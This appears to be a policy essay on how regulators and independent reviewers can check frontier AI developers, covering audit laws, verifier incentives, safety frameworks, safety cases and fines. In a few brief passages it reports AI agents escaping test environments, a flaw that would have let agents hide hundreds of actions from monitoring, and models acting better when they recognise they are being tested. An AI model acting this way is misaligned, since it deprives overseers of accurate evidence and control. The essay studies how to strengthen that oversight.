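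The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departures from the act, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the auditor's method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version, so they may never read the passages the company considers most sensitive, which could well be the ones about weapons and security.

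A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, according to the National Law Review. The engrossed text does not let officials reject the auditor the developer picks. It also does not require developers to rotate auditors, cap the share of an auditor's income that comes from one developer, or clearly bar the auditor from selling the developer other services. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen sold other services to the energy company Enron while auditing it. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and its audits did not expose the accounting fraud that came to light the next year.

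California's 2026 laws on reviewers are SB 813, which deals with independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which deals with AI auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, and given the public a way to report misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for the Attorney General to designate private bodies that could certify developers. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves against injury lawsuits, which would have given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to undergo testing, since state agencies were still recommending mandatory independent testing in November.

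A New York bill would add a "third party verifier" to the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's text defines this as anyone, other than an affiliate, whom the developer engages to verify that it complies with its own framework. This test of independence is looser than Illinois's.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on a reviewer chosen by the company. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company runs its own controls and has an internal team check them. An external auditor or evaluator then checks whether the controls work, and a committee of independent board members receives both sets of reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. According to Business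 Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The board committee may be the accord's most useful feature, because an auditor can complain to the directors if managers ignore a finding, but a regulator might never learn what the auditor found.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. An embedded evaluator might notice things that scheduled reports would omit, such as a team that keeps postponing a test. But unless a contract or statute prevents it, the company decides who comes in, what they see and when they leave.

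The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It keeps at least two at each site, pays them itself, and moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the operator. The AI pledges would be worth more on similar terms. At the least, a company could publish the contract, give up the right to end it over a finding, and let the evaluators talk to regulators without its permission.

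### What happens when the company chooses and pays

The best evidence on hired auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half kept the usual system, in which the plant picked and paid its auditor. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

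Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came more from the incentives than from the kind of people involved. The plants with honest auditors then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

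Gujarat already accredited its auditors and made plants change them periodically, but those safeguards alone had not prevented false reports. The researchers introduced most of their changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. The trial also concerned readings that an engineer can repeat with an instrument. An opinion on whether a safety framework is adequate can't be rechecked that way, so a lenient opinion is harder to expose than a false reading. Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. Gujarat had dozens, but only a few organizations can currently test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

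Some evaluators have tried to avoid the problem by refusing payment from AI companies. METR has said it takes none for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. But an evaluator that depends on access still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and charities may not want to pay indefinitely for work that benefits very rich firms.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

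The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would add federal adequacy reviews by private verifiers, with duties that depend on a developer's tier. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also need a published framework and a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's. The "very large" developers, perhaps five companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed verifier.

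The verifier would continuously assess whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only internally. It could choose how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the planned response was enough. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to issue a supplemental report within seven days. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

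This is a much better cycle than any state has enacted. Its weak point is that verifiers must make a political judgement. The summary defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about how to weigh new medicines against a small chance of mass death, so the same company could pass or fail depending on which one it hired.

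The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. A verifier could also protect itself by recommending every fix it could think of, so developers might get long lists in which the important fixes are hard to find. The developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the department. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

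The duty to retain a verifier would start at least a year after the department first licensed one with the capacity to do the work, so it would never start if no verifier qualified.

As of early December 2026, the bill is far from becoming law. It was referred to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any of these could change who picks the verifier.

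### Keeping adequacy in government hands

The blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026 divides the work differently from the FRONTIER Act. Competent private bodies could carry out compliance reviews under official supervision, but only the government would judge whether each framework is adequate, by comparing it with federal minimum standards. The group considers adequacy a public policy judgement and would never delegate it, however good the private verifiers became.

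Private verifiers would enter in three phases, separately for each of the five areas of risk the blueprint lists: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In the first phase, government staff would examine every developer in all five areas. The second phase would begin in an area once a designated official, such as the Commerce Secretary, certified, using fixed criteria, that there were enough accredited verifiers. Each developer would then face two examinations in that area, one by the government and one by a verifier the developer had picked. In the third phase, verifiers would carry out both examinations, and the government would assign one of the two verifiers.

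The biology company might pick a verifier it knows well, and the government might assign one the company doesn't know. If their reports differed markedly, officials would investigate, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The government would also keep doing some of the examinations itself in every area and phase, so that its staff could still repeat a verifier's work.

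Developers would pay their examination fees into a fund that the regulator administers. The blueprint would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue from any one developer, rotate both the verifiers and the government's own teams, and restrict examiners from taking jobs at companies they had examined. A verifier might have some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same area, but would lose it once the public depended on its work. Passing an examination would never protect a developer from liability, which avoids the problem with the first version of SB 813.

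The blueprint has more of the safeguards from the Gujarat trial than the other schemes do.

| Safeguard in the Gujarat trial | Illinois | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company assigns the reviewer | No | No | The government examines directly, and later assigns one of two verifiers |
| Pay comes from a common fund | No, but the fee can't depend on the result | No | Yes |
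| Someone repeats part of the work | Not required | Commerce can order another assessment | Yes, in every area |
| Reviewers lose out if they are wrong | No | Possible loss of licence | Possible loss of accreditation or a lawsuit |

The blueprint gives no figures for fees, staff or the revenue cap. The verifier that the developer picks would still have the same conflict of interest, and comparing its results with those of an assigned verifier helps only if both measure the same things. But the argument for keeping judgments of adequacy in government is strong, even if officials are no cleverer than verifiers. Voters can hold a government responsible for deciding how much danger is acceptable, but they have no such power over a firm that the developer hired.

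### Whether governments have the staff

Britain is the best counterexample to the usual objection that governments don't have the people for this work. Its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, according to its website, and a budget of about £66 million a year. The European Commission said that year that its AI Office employed more than 125 people, though many of them worked on policy or on promoting the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had roughly 2,800 employees, or about 50 for each American nuclear power plant, although it also licenses medical and industrial uses of nuclear material.

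Reviewing frontier developers would take far fewer people than that. Suppose five developers each need an examination in five areas of risk, and each examination occupies four people for three months. One round would take 25 person-years of work, so two rounds a year would need 50 people. A standing team of six at each company would add 30. Paying all 80 people $400,000 a year would cost $32 million, or $6.4 million per developer. These inputs are guesses, but even if they are wrong by a factor of three, the companies could still cover the cost through fees. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its act.

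Government currently seems more likely to run short of competence than of capacity, though Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the reverse as the number of developers and models grows. The British institute's job advertisements have put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, while American AI companies often advertise several times that. A regulator could fill 80 posts on an ordinary public pay scale and still have no one who can judge an argument about a nerve agent. The group suggests borrowing the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, which would probably help more than extra posts.

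Private verifiers don't solve this problem, because they recruit from the same small group of specialists. Licensing them also takes expertise, since an official who can't judge a safety case will struggle to judge a plan for assessing one. The FRONTIER Act would give the department 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the only fees in the Act's reporting section are for registering developers.

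Large developers will publish much the same framework in California, New York and Illinois, and the three states' offices will compete for the same reviewers if they hire separately. A joint examination team, paid from the fees all three collect, could review the framework and question the company once for every state.

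## Judging whether the steps a developer took were reasonable

A joint examination team would still need a way to judge each company's conduct. It could hold the company to its own safety framework, compare it with other developers, or weigh the burden of a further precaution against the risk it would remove. It could also ask the company for a safety case and look for flaws in the argument. The three state laws clearly support only the check against the company's own framework, while the European Commission could use any of these methods under Article 55.

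### The developer's own framework

A company has little basis for claiming surprise when it is held to its own promises, and an examiner can check most of them without being a biologist. If the biology company promised that 50 testers would attack its filter for two weeks, an examiner should be able to tell from its records whether they did. This check is less useful when a framework promises very little, as many do.

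Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than statements that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that disputes a score can point to the relevant passage.

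| Area | Median company | Best single company | Best score by any company on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms outsiders could verify. In most frameworks, the company said only that it might pause development in some circumstances. An examiner with only such a document has few firm promises to check.

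The low scores don't show that the companies are careless. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and the study covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Companies also get credit for having a commitment, whatever its quality, so one with precise danger thresholds set far too high would score well. SaferAI, which ran the study, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic has since rewritten the framework that the researchers scored.

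A company can also make its framework easier to satisfy. In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would update a safety case after adversarial testing and new analysis of threats. In the third version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The second version also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and the third dropped the figure. xAI removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Because Google DeepMind and xAI can now meet their current frameworks more easily, an examiner should keep the old versions and ask about every promise that has been removed.

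Some companies may also write a separate document for the regulator. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how its practices align with the California law and the EU Code, while its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. The newer framework's risk process covers externally deployed models, and internal models only in some cases where the risk comes from models evading oversight. This is a sensible way to limit legal exposure, and OpenAI may well do more than it states. But a reviewer who used only the newer framework would apply the less demanding of the company's two standards.

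### What comparable developers do

Companies will struggle to call a precaution impractical if a competitor already takes it. Combining the best score any company achieved on each of the 65 criteria gives 54%, three times the median. A reviewer could therefore ask for far more than any single company has promised without inventing a new requirement.

Some of the best commitments come from companies that don't lead the field. G42 promises yearly external audits, and the Korean company Naver plans to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as frontier leaders. One reason may be that a company with less dangerous models gives up little by making ambitious promises.

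Copying other companies helps most with governance, where banks have long used risk committees and internal audits. It helps much less with risk analysis, where a company that matched the best commitment on every point would still score only 39%, possibly because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

The reviewer also has to decide whether to compare a developer with the typical company or the best one. Suppose every company had to reach the median of 18%, and the five below it improved just enough to comply. The median would still be 18% at the next review, so everyone would pass and the standard would not rise. If the reviewer used the best existing commitment on each point, the standard would rise whenever a company improved on it. But a company's new idea may turn out to be useless, and the others shouldn't have to copy it before there is evidence that it works. It would be better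 to ask each company to adopt the best known practice or explain why its own is as good.

Comparing a developer with its rivals misses faults they all share, so negligence law doesn't treat common practice as a complete defence, as Kierans and colleagues explain with the tugboat case. Some frameworks, however, make rivals' conduct part of the standard. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and Google DeepMind compared its models with those already widely available. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in the study, the company might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would also have to admit the overall danger and press the US government to act.

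These clauses resemble Shell's argument that rivals would sell the oil anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful developers. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lapse lowers the standard for all of them.

Developers' safety policies typically provide for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, and set conditions for halting, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company without these would stand out, but this broad agreement doesn't settle how thorough the tests should be. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, the blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Its standards could give reviewers something more precise to apply, though three of the companies under review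 would have had a large part in writing them.

### The cost of a precaution against the risk it removes

Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat decision, later turned its comparison of cost and loss into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

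British safety law demands more, requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel wall, courts have excused employers from a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The courts have never said how many times larger the cost must be, but at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the safety regulator suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones.

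Suppose that the biology company could pay specialists $20 million a year to check suspicious conversations, and that the harm it fears would cost $1 billion. These figures are invented.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the harm without the specialists | 1% | 5% |
| Yearly chance with them | 0.5% | 2% |
| Expected loss they remove each year | $5 million | $30 million |
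| Their yearly cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Hand formula | Not required | Required |
| British test with a factor of ten | Required, because the cost is below $50 million | Required, because the cost is below $300 million |

At the first review, the formula doesn't require the company to spend $20 million to remove $5 million of expected loss, but the British test does. Before the second review, testers find an easy way round the filter and the experts raise their estimates, so both tests now require the specialists.

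The specialists' price and the size of the harm are the same at both reviews, and only the estimates have changed. A court that applied the Hand formula once, at the earlier date, would have excused the company, which might then have relied on the judgment for years. Under the formula, the company did nothing wrong by declining at first, so the reviewer shouldn't punish it for that, but it has no excuse for declining after the second review.

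The reviewer could also work out at the start how much risk the specialists must remove before the company has to use them. With these costs, that is more than two percentage points under the Hand formula and more than 0.2 points under the British test. If the reviewer states those figures in the first finding, both sides know what evidence to look for. The company has a motive not to look, because without new tests it can keep claiming that the risk is 1%. A reviewer should therefore ask for a fresh estimate each time, and assume a higher risk if the company can't support its figure.

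Nobody can measure these probabilities well, however many reviews there are. Suppose five companies go five years without a catastrophe. If the yearly chance at each company were 1%, they would have a clean record 78% of the time, and if it were 5%, 28% of the time. The clean record would be slight evidence for the lower figure, but by the end of the five years the companies would have replaced all their models. Experts can work from the share of attacks that get past the filter, but they must also guess how many people would try, how many of those could make a pathogen, and how far it would spread. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists the lack of rigorous justification for numerical thresholds among the main weaknesses of these policies.

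The size of the loss is just as uncertain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the loss were $200 billion, the plain formula would justify spending $20 million on the specialists if they cut the yearly chance of that loss by 0.01 percentage points. No test of a filter can detect such a small change. With losses this large, an advocate can justify or reject almost any precaution by choosing a probability that nobody can check.

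It is therefore important to settle who has to prove the numbers. In a British prosecution, the company must show that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more, whereas an American claimant has to prove negligence. The British rule is better suited to cases against AI developers because the developers hold most of the evidence.

A reviewer can also overstate the cost of a delay. A three-month delay might lose the company much more than $20 million in sales, but if its customers buy a rival's model instead, most of that loss is the rival's gain. A reviewer who counts the whole amount will find almost every delay too expensive.

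The cost test is most useful for choosing between two precautions against the same harm. If one filter stops twice as many attacks as another for the same money, it is the better buy whether the harm would cost $1 billion or $200 billion. The test can also show that a precaution is a waste of money even if every other developer takes it. Kierans and colleagues recommend that companies document and explain their decisions about such trade-offs, which would at least let a later reviewer see what the companies assumed.

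### Safety cases

A safety case covers a system only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so a company that puts its model to a new use needs a new argument. The developer has to write the argument, so the reviewer doesn't have to know in advance which tests matter. A safety case can also address precautions or dangers that no rule mentions.

According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer typically argues that its model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The biology company can't say that its model lacks the ability, since its own test found that the model helped novices a little, so it has to rely on the filter. It might claim that a novice won't get enough help to make a pathogen, because the filter stops 98% of dangerous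 requests and the company closes the accounts of people who keep trying.

A reviewer can examine each step of this argument. If 2% of requests get through and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The company's safety therefore depends heavily on how quickly it closes accounts and whether people can open new ones, which the 98% figure alone would not have shown.

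A safety case still needs a definition of "safe enough". *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines this as not posing unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. The government has to decide that, perhaps with the help of the cost test. The method is also unfinished. *Safety Cases*, a paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe, but it also lists open questions about how to write and use them.

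Safety cases are also weak because the people who write them usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard. As with the offshore platforms whose operators neglected maintenance, having an accepted document did not guarantee that anyone had looked hard enough.

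In September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly escaped their test environments, OpenAI proposed a partial remedy. It argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody can fully predict.

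A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. A colleague of the people who wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately in a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

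The dissenting report is the best part of OpenAI's guidelines because it assigns someone to prove the case wrong. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. The guidelines also don't cover using models inside the company or releasing them to customers, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. The blogger thezvi thinks full implementation would be a great improvement on current practice but isn't sure it would be enough.

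OpenAI has since said that it introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, including internal and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that these decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. Under the scoring method described above, that wording would score lower than a promise that the group will review them.

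The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that OpenAI's agents could have used a flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A safety case that assumed monitoring covered every action would have been wrong. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

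A reviewer of the biology company would probably do best to start with the promises in its framework, which are easy to check, and then ask the company to explain any point on which it does less than its competitors. After that, the reviewer should rely mostly on the safety case, because it is the only standard that requires the company to explain how its precautions fit together. The cost test can help with the few precautions still in dispute, as long as everyone can see the estimates behind it.

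### Evidence from tests

These judgments depend on evidence about how models behave, and that evidence can be outdated or incomplete before a reviewer reads it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a new model that could work on a task for long periods, then saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and later restored limited access. A reviewer who had seen only the earlier test results would have had no reason to object.

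Common tests also tend to be simpler than real use. In November 2026 Anthropic argued that single-question tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model can refuse a dangerous question and then answer it ten messages later, after the user has gradually changed the context, so a filter that scores 98% on single questions could do much worse over a long conversation.

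Regular retesting helps, but seven of the twelve frameworks in the scoring study barely mentioned how often the company would test. Anthropic scored best on testing frequency because it tied new tests both to the calendar and to the amount of computing power used. A reviewer can treat each test result as expiring after, for example, three months or at the next significant change to the model, whichever comes first. Expired results shouldn't count in a safety case.

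Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. In a 2025 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, models took fewer covert forbidden actions when they were aware of being evaluated. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers would track how often models recognize tests and set limits beyond which a run can't proceed. This is worth requiring, though a low rate could also mean that a model recognizes tests without showing it.

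Repeated reviews let a reviewer check the company's judgement in a way that no single test can. At the first review, the company can write down predictions, such as what share of attacks will get past the filter in normal use and how long it will take to close an abusive account. At the next, the reviewer compares those predictions with the records. If the company predicted that 2% of attacks would succeed and the records show 9%, the reviewer has good reason to distrust its other estimates, including those about catastrophes, which nobody can check.

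## Acting on findings and revising the standard between rounds

A reviewer may find that the biology company underestimated how many attacks get past its filter, but the finding alone doesn't strengthen the filter. Whether the filter improves depends on how willing the company is to fix it and what the reviewer can do if the company refuses.

### From a written comment to a suspension

The reviewer's mildest response is to set out the evidence in a written comment and ask for an explanation. The company may have a good one, such as a new kind of attack that it has already learned to block. If not, the reviewer can ask for a correction plan with dates, for example a better filter in testing within 30 days and in use within 60. If the company misses those dates, the reviewer can publish a notice saying so. The notice should name the company and the subject but not describe the weakness, because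 that would help attackers. An official notice raises fewer First Amendment problems than a compelled report, because the government is the speaker.

A binding order then makes the plan a legal duty, and the company pays a fine if it disobeys. The last step is suspension, which requires the company to withdraw the model, or stop it from answering biology questions, until the filter works.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the classic argument for taking these steps in order in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew the possible responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and loss of a licence at the tip. They borrowed from game theory the idea that in repeated dealings it is often best to cooperate first, retaliate against cheating, and forgive once the other side cooperates again. Persuasion costs little, and a regulator who punishes a well-meaning company at once may teach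 it to hide problems. Harsh penalties matter even if regulators rarely use them, because a company that could lose its licence has a reason to settle early.

The argument depends on the two sides meeting again, which repeated review guarantees. It also depends on regulators moving up the enforcement pyramid, which the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank did too slowly. For AI, even the planned schedule may be too slow. A month for comments, two for the plan, one after publication and one for an order add up to five months, and the length of tasks the best models can complete recently doubled in less time than that. If a delay could lead to many deaths, the reviewer should skip the early steps.

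Americans for Responsible Innovation describes an emergency order that would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case quickly, but would lapse after a fixed period if the court hadn't ruled. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The group also claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is right, a statute with clear limits would protect companies as well as the public.

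The same blueprint suggests halting development or deployment whenever a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. That goes too far as a general rule, because a reviewer could stop a release by raising a weak objection.

Only the EU has something like the whole pyramid.

| Response | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comments | No set procedure | The auditor may recommend improvements | The AI Office can open a structured dialogue |
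| Dated correction plan | None | None | The Commission can make a company's commitments binding |
| Binding order | None | None | The Commission can require a company to comply or to reduce a serious risk |
| Fine | Through a lawsuit by the Attorney General | Through a lawsuit by the Attorney General | Imposed by the Commission |
| Suspension | None | None, though a large developer may not operate without a current registration | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

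### Making each report answer the last findings

Findings are easy to lose between rounds. Some of Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity findings stayed open for sixteen months, and American states' yearly child welfare reports repeated much of the previous year's text. A simple remedy is a numbered list of findings that the reviewer and the company share. Each entry gives the problem, the deadline for fixing it and the evidence needed to close it. The company begins its next report with this list and marks each entry as fixed, not yet fixed (with the reason) or disputed. Only the reviewer can close an entry. If the company wins a dispute, the reviewer should publish the reasoning so that other developers don't have to argue the same point.

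The list can also make escalation depend less on officials' courage. A statute could require a binding order for any entry still open after two reports, unless a named senior official signed a reason for waiting. With quarterly reports, the bank's liquidity findings would have reached that point after about six months, ten months before the run. The bank might still have failed, but a senior official would have had to approve any further delay.

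None of the three state laws sets up such a cycle. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the auditor can recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to respond to them, and the next year's auditor doesn't have to check what happened to them. The FRONTIER Act's 14-day deadline for responding to a verifier would be a better model.

### The size of the fines

A company with $65 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $124,000 a minute.

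| Penalty | Maximum for this company | Time it takes to earn that much |
|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| EU, 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.95 billion | 11 days |

The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million. New York's amended act uses the same two amounts as Illinois. A California Legislature analysis lists a cut in SB 53's cap from $10 million to $1 million among the amendments. The original cap would have equaled about 81 minutes of this company's revenue.

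Suppose a new model would bring in 5% of the company's revenue, and fixing the filter would delay its release by a month, costing about $270 million in sales. If California's fine were its only concern, the company would save money by skipping the fix, even if it were certain to be caught. Under the EU's maximum fine, skipping the fix would cost more on average than the delay if the chance of the full fine exceeded about 14%. That threshold is probably lower because a delay only postpones some sales, but regulators also seldom impose the maximum.

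The state caps apply to each violation, so penalties for several failures could add up, but neither statute defines how to count violations. A company that ran one test three months late might have committed one violation or, if each day counts separately, about 90. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies the civil penalty only to large developers. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report critical safety incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. Illinois's wording has the same gap.

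Illinois also charges $1,000 a day for operating without a current registration, according to National Law Review. Over a year, that comes to about three minutes of revenue for the company with $65 billion in annual revenue. A daily penalty suits overdue findings because the cost of ignoring them keeps rising, but the amount would have to depend on the company's revenue.

A finding can lead to a fine, but it may also drive customers away, and an injured person's lawyer could use it as evidence. The last two effects are hard to predict, though, and for the largest developers the state fines alone are too small to change a release date.

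### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined or sued a developer under any of these laws. The New York and Illinois acts are not yet in force, and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. SB 53 has applied since January, but only the Attorney General can sue under it.

The closest thing to enforcement is Attorney General Rob Bonta's public nuisance and unfair competition suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Press accounts mention no claim under SB 53. Bonta announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued about two months later. SB 53 gave him no intermediate step, such as ordering OpenAI to write a correction plan.

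Bonta is asking a judge for much of what a reviewer could have ordered directly. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports since the attack.

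Bonta also wants $2,500 for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, but courts can find large numbers of violations under California's consumer laws. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. If Bonta can prove that OpenAI misled people, an old consumer statute could therefore cost the company far more than SB 53, which was written for frontier developers. But he would have to prove deception or nuisance, and neither claim settles how good a developer's safeguards have to be.

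### Turning one company's practice into everyone's minimum

Most findings are about a company that needs to catch up, but occasionally a reviewer finds a practice that is better than expected. Suppose one of five developers closes abusive accounts within two hours, while the others take between one day and two weeks. The reviewer would first check the company's records to confirm that the fast method works and doesn't shut out too many innocent users. The reviewer would then describe the practice to the other four, without revealing trade secrets, and ask them to match it or explain why they can't. After they reply, the regulator could require every developer to close abusive accounts within, say, one day, by any method.

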